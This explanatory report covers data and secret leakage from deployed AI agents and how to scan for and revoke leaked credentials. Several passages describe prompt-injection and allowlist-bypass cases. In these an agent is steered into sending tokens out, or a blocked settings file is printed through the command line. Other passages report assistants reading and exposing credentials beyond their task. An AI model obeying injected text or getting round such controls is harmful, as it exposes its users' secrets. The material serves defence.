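# Protecting secrets and preventing data leaks in deployed AI systems

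## The data, the secrets and the ways out of a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is a language model that an organisation has connected to its own data and put to use. The model usually runs on a supplier's computers. The organisation adds software that supplies the model with documents, keeps records and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. These systems answer customers, write code and sort email, all of which require access to information the organisation would rather keep private.

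A deployed AI system can leak ordinary private data, such as a customer's address or an unsigned contract, and it can also leak secrets. A secret, or credential, is a value that grants access to whoever holds it, such as a password, an API key or an access token. Leaking a secret is usually worse than leaking a record, because a thief with the database password can get into the database without using the AI system.

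Security engineers use the word egress for data leaving a system by any route. Most egress is part of the system's normal work, such as a support tool sending a reply. Exfiltration is egress in which an attacker causes data to reach someone who should not have it. Stolen data and legitimate replies often leave by the same route, so banning all egress would make the system useless. Protecting the data has to start with knowing what the system holds and where each piece of it can go.

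### One request, from inbox to ticket

Suppose a company that sells accounting software runs a support agent. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, running code or browsing. The support agent reads incoming email, queries the customer database, fetches web pages, runs code and updates support tickets. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The harness is the software around the model that runs its tool calls and applies permissions. The model only produces text, so when people say the agent "queried the database", the model wrote a request in an agreed format and the harness ran it. Because the harness is ordinary code, it can block a request instead of running it.

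A customer writes that her invoice export fails. She attaches the broken file and links to a page where her bank describes the format it expects.

The harness first assembles a prompt, the text the model will read. The prompt contains the company's standing instructions, the customer's email and any notes in the agent's memory, which the harness saves from earlier conversations. Memory is easy to overlook as a store of private data. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which the researcher Ayush Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer from the memory of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. A rule restricted which web addresses Claude's page-fetching tool could open, but it failed to prevent the leak because it allowed links that appeared in pages the tool had already fetched. Anthropic fixed the flaw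 by no longer allowing those links.

Next the harness sends the prompt to the model provider, so an outside company now has a copy of the customer's email. How long the provider keeps it depends on the contract. Some providers offer zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and responses after processing them. Buyers cannot easily check that promise, and providers have had leaks.

The model answers with a request for the customer's record. To run the query, the harness needs the database password, which many deployments keep in a settings file (often named .env) or in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Any code with the right permissions can read either. By default, Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked access to files that a project had excluded from version control, which usually include settings files. Willison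 (2026), in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a November 2025 test in which the security firm PromptArmor exposed the tool to a poisoned web page. The file-reading tools blocked access to the settings file, but the model printed it from the command line, which the rule did not cover. Google listed this kind of data theft among the tool's known issues and said it was working on fixes. A credential broker offers stronger protection. It is a service outside the agent's environment that attaches the real secret to an approved request, so the settings file does not need to contain the secret.

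The record comes back with a name, an address and a year of invoices. All of it is now in the prompt, and because a harness typically resends the conversation at every step, the provider receives it several times. The agent then fetches the bank's page. This is also egress, because the server receives the full web address the agent asked for, including any data packed into it. The agent runs a script in the sandbox, finds a date in the wrong format, and writes up the ticket through a connector that uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Finally, it drafts a reply.

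The harness also keeps logs. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and every tool call. The advice is sound, but following it puts another complete copy of the customer's invoices in logs that a different set of people can read.

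### The exit register

An exit register lists every way out of the system, with the data each one can carry, the control on it and the person or team responsible for that control. Most of the controls are ordinary software. The company can give the harness an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions, and have it refuse everything else. It can route the sandbox's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays network requests and can inspect, change or refuse them. Controls that recognise sensitive data in transit and block, mask or report it are called data-loss prevention (DLP). The company can also plant canaries, which are fake secrets, links or documents whose use reveals that someone has read them. For example, a made-up customer record can include an email address that exists nowhere else, so any message to that address means the record has leaked.

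For the support agent, a first version of the register might look like this.

| Way out | Data within reach | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text (the reply to the customer) | Anything in the prompt | DLP check on the draft; delivery only to the address on the account | Head of support |
| Links and images in replies and tickets | Anything in the prompt, packed into a web address | Harness removes images and any link off the allowlist | Application team |
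| Ticket updates and other tool calls | Customer record, internal notes | Write access to the current ticket only | Ticketing administrator |
| Web-page fetches | Anything in the prompt, packed into a web address | Allowlist in the harness | Application team |
| Network connections from the sandbox | Files and environment variables in the sandbox | Proxy with an allowlist; credential broker | Platform team |
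| Memory | One customer's details, surfacing in another's session | Separate memory for each customer | Application team |
| Logs | Full prompts, responses and tool results | Masking of secrets before storage; short retention; few readers | Security team |
| Model provider | Everything in every prompt | Zero data retention terms; fewer fields per query | Procurement and legal |
| Other suppliers (ticketing, monitoring) | Whatever the company sends them | Contract terms; canary records | Procurement and legal |

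"Anything in the prompt" appears repeatedly in the data column. The exits differ far more in their routes than in the data they can carry, so a company that carefully guards the reply but forgets about images has protected very little.

An entry in the control column can also be weaker than it looks. Willison records two examples. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, lets code connect only to a short list of domains. In January 2026, PromptArmor pointed out that the list included Anthropic's own API, and that an attacker with an Anthropic account could have the agent upload files there. The email tool Superhuman trusted images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, and a form will store whatever data arrives in its web address. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix. Both allowlists worked as configured, but the developers had judged destinations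 by reputation when they needed to check whether a stranger could collect data there.

DLP should be treated with similar suspicion. A detector's recall is the share of sensitive items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly flags. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 replies a day, five of which contain sensitive data. With 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, the detector catches four or five of those but also stops about 20 harmless replies, which someone has to read.

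### Accidents, attackers and suppliers

A register shows where data can leave but not why a leak happens, and the cause determines which controls might work.

Some leaks are accidental. An agent might run too broad a query and quote the wrong customer's invoice, or attach a screenshot with another account visible in the corner. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* warns that an agent working through a long task can attempt an unsafe shortcut, such as an overly broad command, with no attacker involved. Accidental leaks are the easiest for data loss prevention (DLP) tools to catch because the data isn't disguised.

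A customer's secrets can be stolen from a supplier without the customer seeing it happen. The Japanese technology site ITmedia, in *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, summarised a Google threat report of September 2026 that included a break-in at a company that generates media with AI. The attackers took source code, prompts, scripts and secrets and used them for extortion. If they had also taken a customer's API key, the customer could not have detected the theft from its own harness or logs. Customers can limit the damage from such a breach by sending the supplier less beforehand and being able to revoke the key quickly.

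The remaining cause is an attacker who steers the model. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. In August 2025 the security vendor Zenity demonstrated this against a chain of tools much like the support agent's. Companies often connect the Zendesk help desk to the Jira tracker so that a support email automatically becomes a ticket. Zenity sent such an email with hidden instructions. When a developer asked the coding tool Cursor to look at the ticket, the model at least sometimes found an access token in the company's code and sent it to an outside web address. No control in the chain separated a stranger's text from the developer's request. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to connect only MCP servers that draw on trusted content. This advice does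 little to fix the problem, and Willison thinks it is very difficult to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of a model.

Permissions didn't protect the victim here. Access control checks who is asking and what that person or program may see. The developer was entitled to read the code and Cursor was working for the developer, so every check passed. The support agent has the same weakness. It needs permission to read the customer table to do its job, and it carries out an injected instruction with that same permission.

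David C explains the root of this by comparing it to SQL injection, a web attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database doesn't run data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Older software had a related flaw, the "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into acting on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should plan for the confusion instead of expecting to cure it.

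One rule he passes on, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model handling someone's text should drop to that person's privileges. For the support agent this is quite practical. While the agent works on a customer's email, the harness lets it query that customer's row and no other, and a malicious customer can then steal only her own invoices. (The harness does have to verify the sender, since anyone can type a false address into an email.)

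OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing agents to human support staff. A company expects people to lie to its support workers, so it caps the refunds a worker can give and accepts that some lies will succeed. OpenAI's engineers likewise look for a source, meaning a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, and they put controls between the two. They also report that filters on incoming text don't usually catch fully developed attacks. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked against ChatGPT half the time in testing. This admission is more believable because OpenAI sells agents and has an incentive to make them sound safe.

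### Attempts on the open web

Most of the cases so far are demonstrations by researchers, and there is less evidence of real attempts. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google's staff looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each hit, and checked the results by hand. Hits in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

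Google gave no absolute number, so the 32% could be growth from a very small base. Much of what the search found was pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and attempts by site owners to keep AI agents away. Only "a small number" aimed at stealing data, and the example Google showed came from a site author running an experiment.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive. They confirmed 12,075 embedded instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight pages in every million, spread over just 285 hosts. Site operators had placed about four-fifths of the instructions on their own sites, often to protect content or to spot AI visitors. The team also had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, up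 to 8% of the time. When the page's structure was kept, compliance fell to around 1% or less.

These low numbers probably undercount the attacks that matter. Both teams searched for known phrases, which finds crude attempts. OpenAI's engineers say the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, and a plausible business email contains no known phrase to search for. Web archives also don't include email inboxes, where the support agent is most exposed because any stranger can write to it.

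Criminals interested in indirect prompt injection seem to be after money at least as much as data. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Forcepoint found a web page with a complete PayPal transaction set out for AI agents that can make payments. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites pushing agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Both companies sell security products.

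### Removing one of three conditions

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together leave a system open to data theft: it has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could control), and it has a way to send data out. The support agent meets all three because it has access to the customer database, the inbox, and most of the exits in the exit register.

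His remedy is to remove one of the conditions entirely, which works no matter how cleverly an attacker words an email. The alternative is to detect attacks, but he considers the 95% catch rates that vendors advertise a failing grade. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 emails has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). A real attacker learns from failures and should do better than that.

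Willison also thinks the way out is the easiest condition to remove. By mid-2025, vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he had tracked, usually by locking down the route the data took. In June 2026, OpenAI applied the idea in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests, though OpenAI doesn't claim that it keeps injections out. The mode reduces functionality somewhat, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it only for people at elevated risk. Willison likes the design but infers that ChatGPT without it is not robust against a determined attacker.

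The best argument against restricting agents is that models are getting much harder to fool, so the added security may soon not justify making a useful agent less capable. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to attack its coding agent in "auto mode", where an automatic check replaces most requests for human approval. None of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against its models. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. But within three weeks, according to Willison (2026) in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said got past auto mode 80% of the time.

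Academic results also show that training helps but a patient attacker can still get in. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a method for training small models to resist injection, from a team at the University of Waterloo and two other universities. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time against the trained models. Attackers who kept rewriting their prompts for about 250 tries still broke up to 10% of 40 tasks that the team had picked as known weak spots. Gavish (2026), of Google's security staff, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on" from.

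The support agent has to read email from strangers and can't help customers without their records, so the company has to limit its exits. The company can remove several of them with little loss, since support replies don't need images and the sandbox can parse a file without a network connection. The agent still has to reply, but if it can see only one customer's account and reply only to the address on that account, an attacker can't steal much. The bank's web page is harder to secure because the customer could link to anything. The company might cut a different condition there by giving the page to a separate model call that has no customer data and can return only a few fixed fields, such as the expected date format.

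## Finding leaked secrets and revoking them

The exit register limits what can leave the support agent, but some of the company's secrets have probably leaked already. Developers paste a key into code to get something working and forget to take it out. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), people added 28.65 million new secrets to public code on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, during 2025. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets, so it benefits from a high count, but even a tenth of that number would be a serious problem. The company needs to find its leaked secrets before an attacker does and revoke them.

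### How a scanner recognises a secret

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Credentials with a known format are the easiest to find. Many providers' keys have a fixed prefix and length, and some include a checksum, a few characters calculated from the others, which lets a scanner reject made-up strings. Rules for these formats rarely flag anything harmless. GitGuardian found 55.4% of the secrets in its 2025 count with service-specific rules. But someone has to write a rule for each provider, and new providers keep appearing. GitGuardian found 113,000 new keys for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2025, and cites them as an example of how protection lags behind new services.

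Passwords and many home-made tokens have no fixed format. For these, scanners rely on the fact that machine-generated keys look random. The usual measure of randomness is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string that is character i, the sum runs over the different characters in the string, and H is measured in bits per character. In "password", the letter s appears twice in eight characters and the other six letters appear once each. The s contributes 2/8 × 2 = 0.5 bits and each of the others contributes 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, for a total of 2.75. A 40-character key drawn at random from a set of 64 characters usually scores about 4.8. The scanner flags strings that score above a threshold set between these two values.

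The formula counts characters and ignores their order, so "abcdefgh" scores 3 bits, higher than "password". Entropy is close to useless for short passwords, because a string of n characters can't score more than log₂ n. An eight-character password scores at most 3 bits, even if a machine picked every character at random. Entropy causes false alarms too, because file checksums and software-assigned identification numbers score just as high as keys written in the same characters, but usually don't grant access to anything. Scanners therefore also check the context, such as whether the string is next to the word "token".

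A scanner can settle some doubtful cases with a live validity check, by trying the string on the service it seems to belong to. If the service accepts the string, it is a working secret, but a lack of response reveals very little. Each service needs its own check, and GitGuardian tracks more than 1,270 providers. A scanner outside a company's network also can't test a password for a database inside it.

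GitGuardian estimates that a team that deals only with secrets it can validate will miss 46% of the critical ones. "Critical" here means a score of at least 85 out of 100 on GitGuardian's own risk scale, which is part of what it sells, so the exact figure isn't very reliable. But secrets that can't be validated still matter, because a production password that no scanner can test is more dangerous than a working key to an empty test account.

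Attackers also check whether stolen keys still work. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which AI agents tested stolen keys. In one operation, the agents also graded each key by what it could reach. Amazon says it disrupted the campaign in November 2026.

### Code and its full history

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a program that records a project's history. A commit is a saved snapshot of the project, a repository is the project with all its commits, and a push copies new commits from a developer's machine to a shared server such as GitHub. If a developer commits a key and deletes it in the next commit, the key is still in the earlier snapshot, where anyone with a copy of the repository can read it.

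GitGuardian tested how easily an AI agent finds leaked secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article sponsored by GitGuardian, describes the experiment. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated repository, some in configuration files and others in old commits or on side branches (parallel versions of the code). They then ran an AI agent on it using a build of ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing that attackers had adopted. This build had no secret scanner, and the agent used search commands that developers use every day. It found eight of the nine credentials in every run where it investigated the repository.

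One of the eight was a cloud key that the researchers had deleted in the very next commit. The agent started looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for a general security review. The model declined to use what it found. The repository was simulated and small enough to search easily, so eight out of nine should not be taken as the recall rate for real code. But the experiment shows that deleting a key from the current files does not protect it from an attacker of ordinary skill.

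Private repositories need the same scan. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. The internal repositories presumably belong to organisations that use its product, so the two groups may differ in other ways. GitGuardian attributes the gap to developers taking less care when they think no outsider will read the code, which is still plausible.

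### Files that agents use and leave behind

AI systems have added new places where secrets collect. An MCP server usually needs a credential for the tool it connects to, and many developers write it into the configuration file. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP-related files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them still worked when it found them. It partly blames the setup guides for several popular servers, which show the key inside the configuration file. Developers who follow these guides publish their keys if they commit the file to a public repository.

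A coding agent can also write secrets to disk without the developer noticing. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, the security company Apiiro studied a settings file used by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asks permission before it runs a command. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the exact command, including any password in it, to the settings file so that it can recognise the command next time.

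Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, in 103,617 repositories. About 2% of those repositories (1,994) had copies containing secrets, 2,539 in all. The secrets included an administrator-level cloud key belonging to a database vendor and the owner password of a medical-records database.

An ignore rule, which keeps a file out of Git commits, failed to prevent these leaks. Claude Code adds the rule to the developer's personal Git settings rather than to the project, so it doesn't apply on other machines. It also can't remove a file that someone has already committed. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that people must have created and committed these copies by hand, because the tool ignores the file automatically. But Apiiro also found that in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file, which is hard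 to reconcile with Cherny's explanation. Cherny also said that the team was looking into how to prevent the leaks.

Scanners missed many of these secrets, as the entropy formula would predict. Apiiro reports that Gitleaks and TruffleHog, two widely used scanners, mostly missed passwords typed into a command. Such a password has no provider's prefix and is often an ordinary word. A scanner for agent settings has to parse the command and treat whatever follows a password option as a secret, even if it looks like ordinary text. Developers can avoid the problem by having the command refer to a variable that a secrets manager fills in when the command runs. They should also delete any saved permission that contains a secret in plain text.

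Apiiro found more secrets in agents' memory files, chat transcripts and the notes agents write when handing over a task. GitGuardian found over 180 secrets in public workspaces of OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, within days of its surge in popularity in January 2026. One of them gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation. Google's threat researchers say that operators of credential-stealing malware are extending their searches to the configuration files of AI development tools, Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports.

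Scanning published files misses secrets that an agent reads and sends to its provider. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case that the security company NordLayer found with its own monitoring product. A quality engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to an access token in a settings file. The file also held production passwords and credentials for the human-resources and business-intelligence systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

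When the assistant later worked in a fresh copy of the project without that file, it printed all the computer's environment variables instead, exposing more passwords. It then noted in its output that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them.

No attacker was involved, and nothing suggests that anyone misused the passwords. The mistake was keeping a token the assistant needed in the same file as several credentials it didn't need, with nothing to stop it from reading them all. NordLayer recommends separating sensitive credentials, keeping valuable ones in a vault (a store that releases a secret only to approved users and programs) and monitoring what agents read. Scanning the assistant's transcripts would have caught the problem after the first session, but scanning the repository would probably have found nothing, because the settings file doesn't seem to have been part of it.

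### Logs, tickets and developers' machines

Any secret the support agent reads will end up in its logs, so the scanner should cover those too. Companies that publish agent logs shouldn't assume the model's reasoning will stay hidden, because Panfilov and colleagues showed in 2026 that hidden reasoning text in published logs could be recovered.

Secrets leak through tickets and chat more often than many security teams expect. In GitGuardian's data, 28% of incidents in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of these as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. People often paste credentials into chat during an outage, when they need the most powerful ones and have little time to think.

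Secrets can leak through public discussion threads. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who deleted most of the storage accounts they targeted in a victim's cloud. Microsoft found that the password of one application involved had appeared in a public GitHub issue, but couldn't confirm that the attacker got in that way.

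Secrets in free text are hard to find with a pattern-matching scanner. For example, a customer might write that the password is the dog's name followed by 2019. Microsoft sells a scanner that uses language models to search such material, including screenshots. *Introducing Agentic Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026) describes it as a series of separate steps for detecting, verifying and interpreting a possible credential. This approach suits tickets and email, but the scanner is also an AI system that reads secrets, so it needs its own row in the exit register.

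In late 2025, attackers spread malware called Shai-Hulud 2 through packages of shared code, and it collected secrets from the machines that installed them. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 of those machines and found 33,185 unique secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting it from one settings file probably leaves about seven other copies. Servers that build and test software made up 59% of the machines, and a scan of laptops would miss them.

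### Do coding agents leak more secrets than people?

GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line in the commit message that names the tool as co-author.

GitGuardian's counting method is reasonably careful. It scans public commits and counts matches for strongly structured keys directly. For rules that produce more false alarms, it counts a string only if it judges the first occurrence valid. It then applies a machine-learning filter and drops repositories with extreme leak rates. GitGuardian also reprocessed earlier years with the same method, so a change of method shouldn't explain the 34% rise in secrets between 2024 and 2025. Public commits rose by 43% in the same period, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

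GitGuardian's figures for Claude Code are less consistent. The monthly chart peaks in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. The yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, so the headline figure of 3.2% must be counted differently. The headline also compares Claude Code with all public commits, while the monthly chart compares it with commits by humans alone.

Even with consistent numbers, the comparison wouldn't show that Claude Code causes leaks. From April onward, its commits contained about twice as many lines as human ones, so twice as many leaks per commit would be the same rate per line. The people and projects probably differed too. Someone using a coding agent to build a new app that calls five outside services has more keys to leak than someone fixing a bug in an old library. But some developers use AI without the co-author line, and their commits count as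 human, which could hide part of a real difference.

By December the Claude Code rate had dropped to 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as the human rate. GitGuardian links the drop to the release of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 model in late September, but the decline had started after August, so the model can't be the whole explanation. GitGuardian also warns against treating the gap as a simple tool failure, since developers decide what to accept and push.

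A convincing test would randomly assign developers to do similar tasks with or without the agent, then compare leaks per line of code. Apiiro's study is better evidence that the agent contributes to leaks, because it traces the path of a secret from an approved command to a public file. It doesn't show how often those developers would have leaked the same password without the agent.

### Before the commit, at the push and afterwards

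A company can run a secret scanner at three points, and each makes up for a weakness in the others. A pre-commit check runs on the developer's machine before Git saves the change. It is the best place to catch a secret because the secret never enters the Git history. But every developer has to install it, and anyone, including a coding agent trying to get a commit through, can skip it with a single option.

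False alarms make developers more likely to skip or ignore a pre-commit check. At GitGuardian's average of about 15 secrets per 1,000 commits, a check that wrongly flags 2% of harmless commits would block roughly 20 of them for every 15 secrets it could catch. A pre-commit check should look only for known secret formats and apply a few reliable rules, such as blocking any commit that contains an agent's settings file.

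A check that runs on the server when code is pushed covers every developer, regardless of what they have installed. GitHub's version, Push Protection, blocks pushes that contain common types of credential. GitGuardian thinks it helps explain why the number of secrets per repository has stayed stable while the amount of code has grown rapidly. It is more likely to miss keys from new providers. When it blocks a push, the developer has to remove the secret from the local commits as well, since adding a new commit that deletes the key would still leave it in the earlier commit being pushed.

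Scanning afterwards catches secrets that earlier checks missed, and it is the only way to find those already in years of existing history. According to Infobae, GitHub's scanner covers a repository's full history and all its branches, as well as comments and discussions, and is free for public repositories. A later scan can use slower and less certain rules, because a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't stop anyone's work. It should also run again whenever the rules improve. Any secret it finds in public code has already leaked, so the company has to revoke it.

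### A theft in five minutes

In November 2026 Microsoft described an attack that left little time to revoke the leaked secret. An AI agent searched public GitHub, found a client secret (a password that an application uses to sign in), and used it to sign in to the victim's Microsoft cloud as that application. Five minutes after the search began, the agent was taking data from the victim's Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets. According to Help Net Security's sponsored account, some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and it succeeded with the right one about 28 seconds later.

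The summary of Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) says that attackers used ARTEX, the framework in GitGuardian's experiment, to search GitHub for application secrets. It attributes the later break-ins to "agents operating on behalf of threat actors", without naming the software. News reports nevertheless often attribute the five-minute theft to ARTEX. The sponsored article places it in a campaign built on ARTEX, whereas Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributes the case to agentic software in general.

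ARTEX was certainly part of the wider campaign and may well have carried out this theft, but the attribution is less firm than the headlines imply. Whether ARTEX was responsible makes little difference to the defence. GitGuardian has catalogued about 45 such frameworks, counting variants, and only four include a secret scanner, but the others can find secrets with ordinary commands.

The five-minute figure also comes from a single case, and Infobae points out that it is not an average. Other attacks have been much slower. The Hacker News' *UNC6426 Exploits nx npm Supply-Chain Attack to Gain AWS Admin Access* (2026) describes thieves who stole a developer's GitHub token and waited two days before using it. They had full control of the victim's Amazon cloud within 72 hours. Revoking the token on the first day would have closed that route.

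### Revoking a secret, in order

The company **revokes** a leaked secret by telling the service that issued it to stop accepting it. Deleting the file or making the repository private doesn't do this. GitGuardian found that about 18% of the exposed container registries (stores of packaged software) it had scanned went offline within weeks, but in several cases the secrets from them still worked.

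Many companies never revoke their leaked secrets. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Some of these are surely worthless test keys, but most probably aren't. GitGuardian thinks companies don't revoke leaked secrets because they don't know what revoking them would break. This is probably right, since the same key may be used in several programs and in a supplier's system.

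Fear of an outage also creates a dispute over whether to replace a credential before finding out which applications depend on it. Help Net Security's sponsored article advises teams to find out first. That is sensible for routine changes, but when a working secret is in public code, the delay gives an attacker more time, and a short outage is usually less harmful than a stolen database. Teams can avoid this dilemma by recording what each secret is for when they create it. For the support agent, the register's owner column is a good place to start.

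Contacting the issuer of a leaked credential sometimes gets it revoked faster than contacting its owner. GitGuardian and Google matched leaked private keys to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, then sent more than 4,000 warning emails to 600 organisations. Fewer than 10% responded. When the researchers contacted the certificate authorities that had issued the certificates, the authorities revoked them.

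The company replaces the leaked secret with a new one that has only the permissions the application needs, and stores it in a vault instead of the file that leaked. A short-lived token is better where the service supports one, because a leaked copy soon expires. The company also has to replace every other secret the attacker could have reached, and there can be many of them.

TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* shows what can happen when stolen secrets aren't replaced. In May 2026, someone used secrets stolen from Microsoft's automated build system to publish malicious packages. The packages came down quickly, but Microsoft apparently never replaced the secrets, and someone, probably the same attacker, used them again to compromise 73 repositories.

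Each secret belongs to an identity, which is an account or application. To find out whether an attacker has used the secret, the company checks the identity's sign-in and access logs from the moment the secret first appeared in the exposed place, which may be years before the scanner found it. Failed logins won't reveal much, because an attacker with a valid secret gets in on the first try. More useful signs are a new network address, activity at an unusual hour, or a program reading data it has never needed before.

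Monitoring spending can also help detect leaked keys. *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes how an attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent at METR, an AI research organisation, and got the agent to reveal the key for its model provider. The attacker used the key for about three weeks, consuming credits that METR valued at around $600,000. A spending alert could have helped METR stop this sooner.

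An intruder with enough permissions can create another way in, which revoking the leaked secret may not close. In the case of the stolen GitHub token, the attackers used an overly powerful automated account to create a new administrator role. Revoking the original token after that would have left them in control. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes another campaign, in which a compromised application gave itself the highest administrator role in one victim's system and the attackers planted new secrets that would work until 2028. The company should find and remove any keys, accounts and roles the intruder created. It should also end any open sessions, since some services let a session continue after the secret behind it is revoked.

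After revoking the secret, the company can rewrite the repository's history to remove it from old commits. This stops scanners from raising the same alarm again and keeps other people from copying the secret. This step comes last because it protects the least, since it doesn't change copies that other people have already made, and a revoked secret does little harm in any copy.

### A response-time budget

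A response-time budget sets how long the company may take to revoke a leaked secret after finding it. The five-minute theft is a useful benchmark, although the five minutes were measured from when the attacker began searching, not from when the secret leaked. A company usually can't see that search, but it can control how long a leaked secret keeps working.

Suppose attackers search a given public repository once a day on average, at random times. The chance that at least one search finds a secret that stays live for t days is 1 − e⁻ᵗ. If the company revokes the secret after five minutes, the chance is about 0.3%. After an hour it is 4%, and after three days, which is quick for many ticket queues, it is 95%. The true rate of searches could be much higher or lower, but the chance always grows the longer the secret stays live.

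For the company with the support agent, the budget might look like this.

| What the scanner found | Who revokes it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Working key in newly published code | Automatic | Five minutes from the push |
| Likely password in newly published code, impossible to test | Engineer on call | One hour |
| Working key in a private repository, ticket, log or transcript | Owner of the key | Same day |
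| Working key in old public code | Automatic, followed by a full log review | Five minutes from discovery |

No person can reliably meet the five-minute limit, because someone has to see the alert, understand it and find the right administration page. The company therefore has to let software revoke the key without human approval. This is safest when the scanner has confirmed that the key works, because a false alarm then can't shut down a healthy service. Automatic revocation will still cause an occasional outage, so the company should try it on unimportant keys first and time the whole process in regular drills.

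The theft that Microsoft described could happen twelve times in an hour. The company accepts that risk when a string may not be a secret, because otherwise an automatic system would keep changing passwords that nobody had leaked. Attackers have probably already found any keys in old public code, so most of the effort there should go into checking the logs.

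## Letting an agent use a credential without holding it

A company that revokes a leaked key has to issue a new one, and an agent that can read the new key can leak it too. Software outside the agent's environment can instead attach the ticketing system's key to the support agent's updates, so the agent doesn't need to know the key.

Few companies seem to let agents use credentials without holding them. Okta's *Threat Research* found that the most common ways of authorising agents expose highly privileged secrets. Okta sells identity products, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the keys that GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files also support it.

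### Four ways to supply a credential

The weakest choice is a long-lived key in an environment variable or settings file. It takes almost no effort to set up, and nearly every service accepts one. Posta (2026) argues in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that prompt injection and accidental disclosure lead to the same failure, in which the key leaves the agent and still works. If the key leaks, though, someone has to find every program that uses it.

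A narrowly scoped key can leak as easily as a broad one, but a thief can do less with it. For example, someone who steals the support agent's key might be able to update tickets but not export them or create users. Someone has to work out which permissions each agent uses, create a separate key for it, and revise the permissions when its job changes. Some services offer only "read" and "write" permissions, which limits how narrow a key can be.

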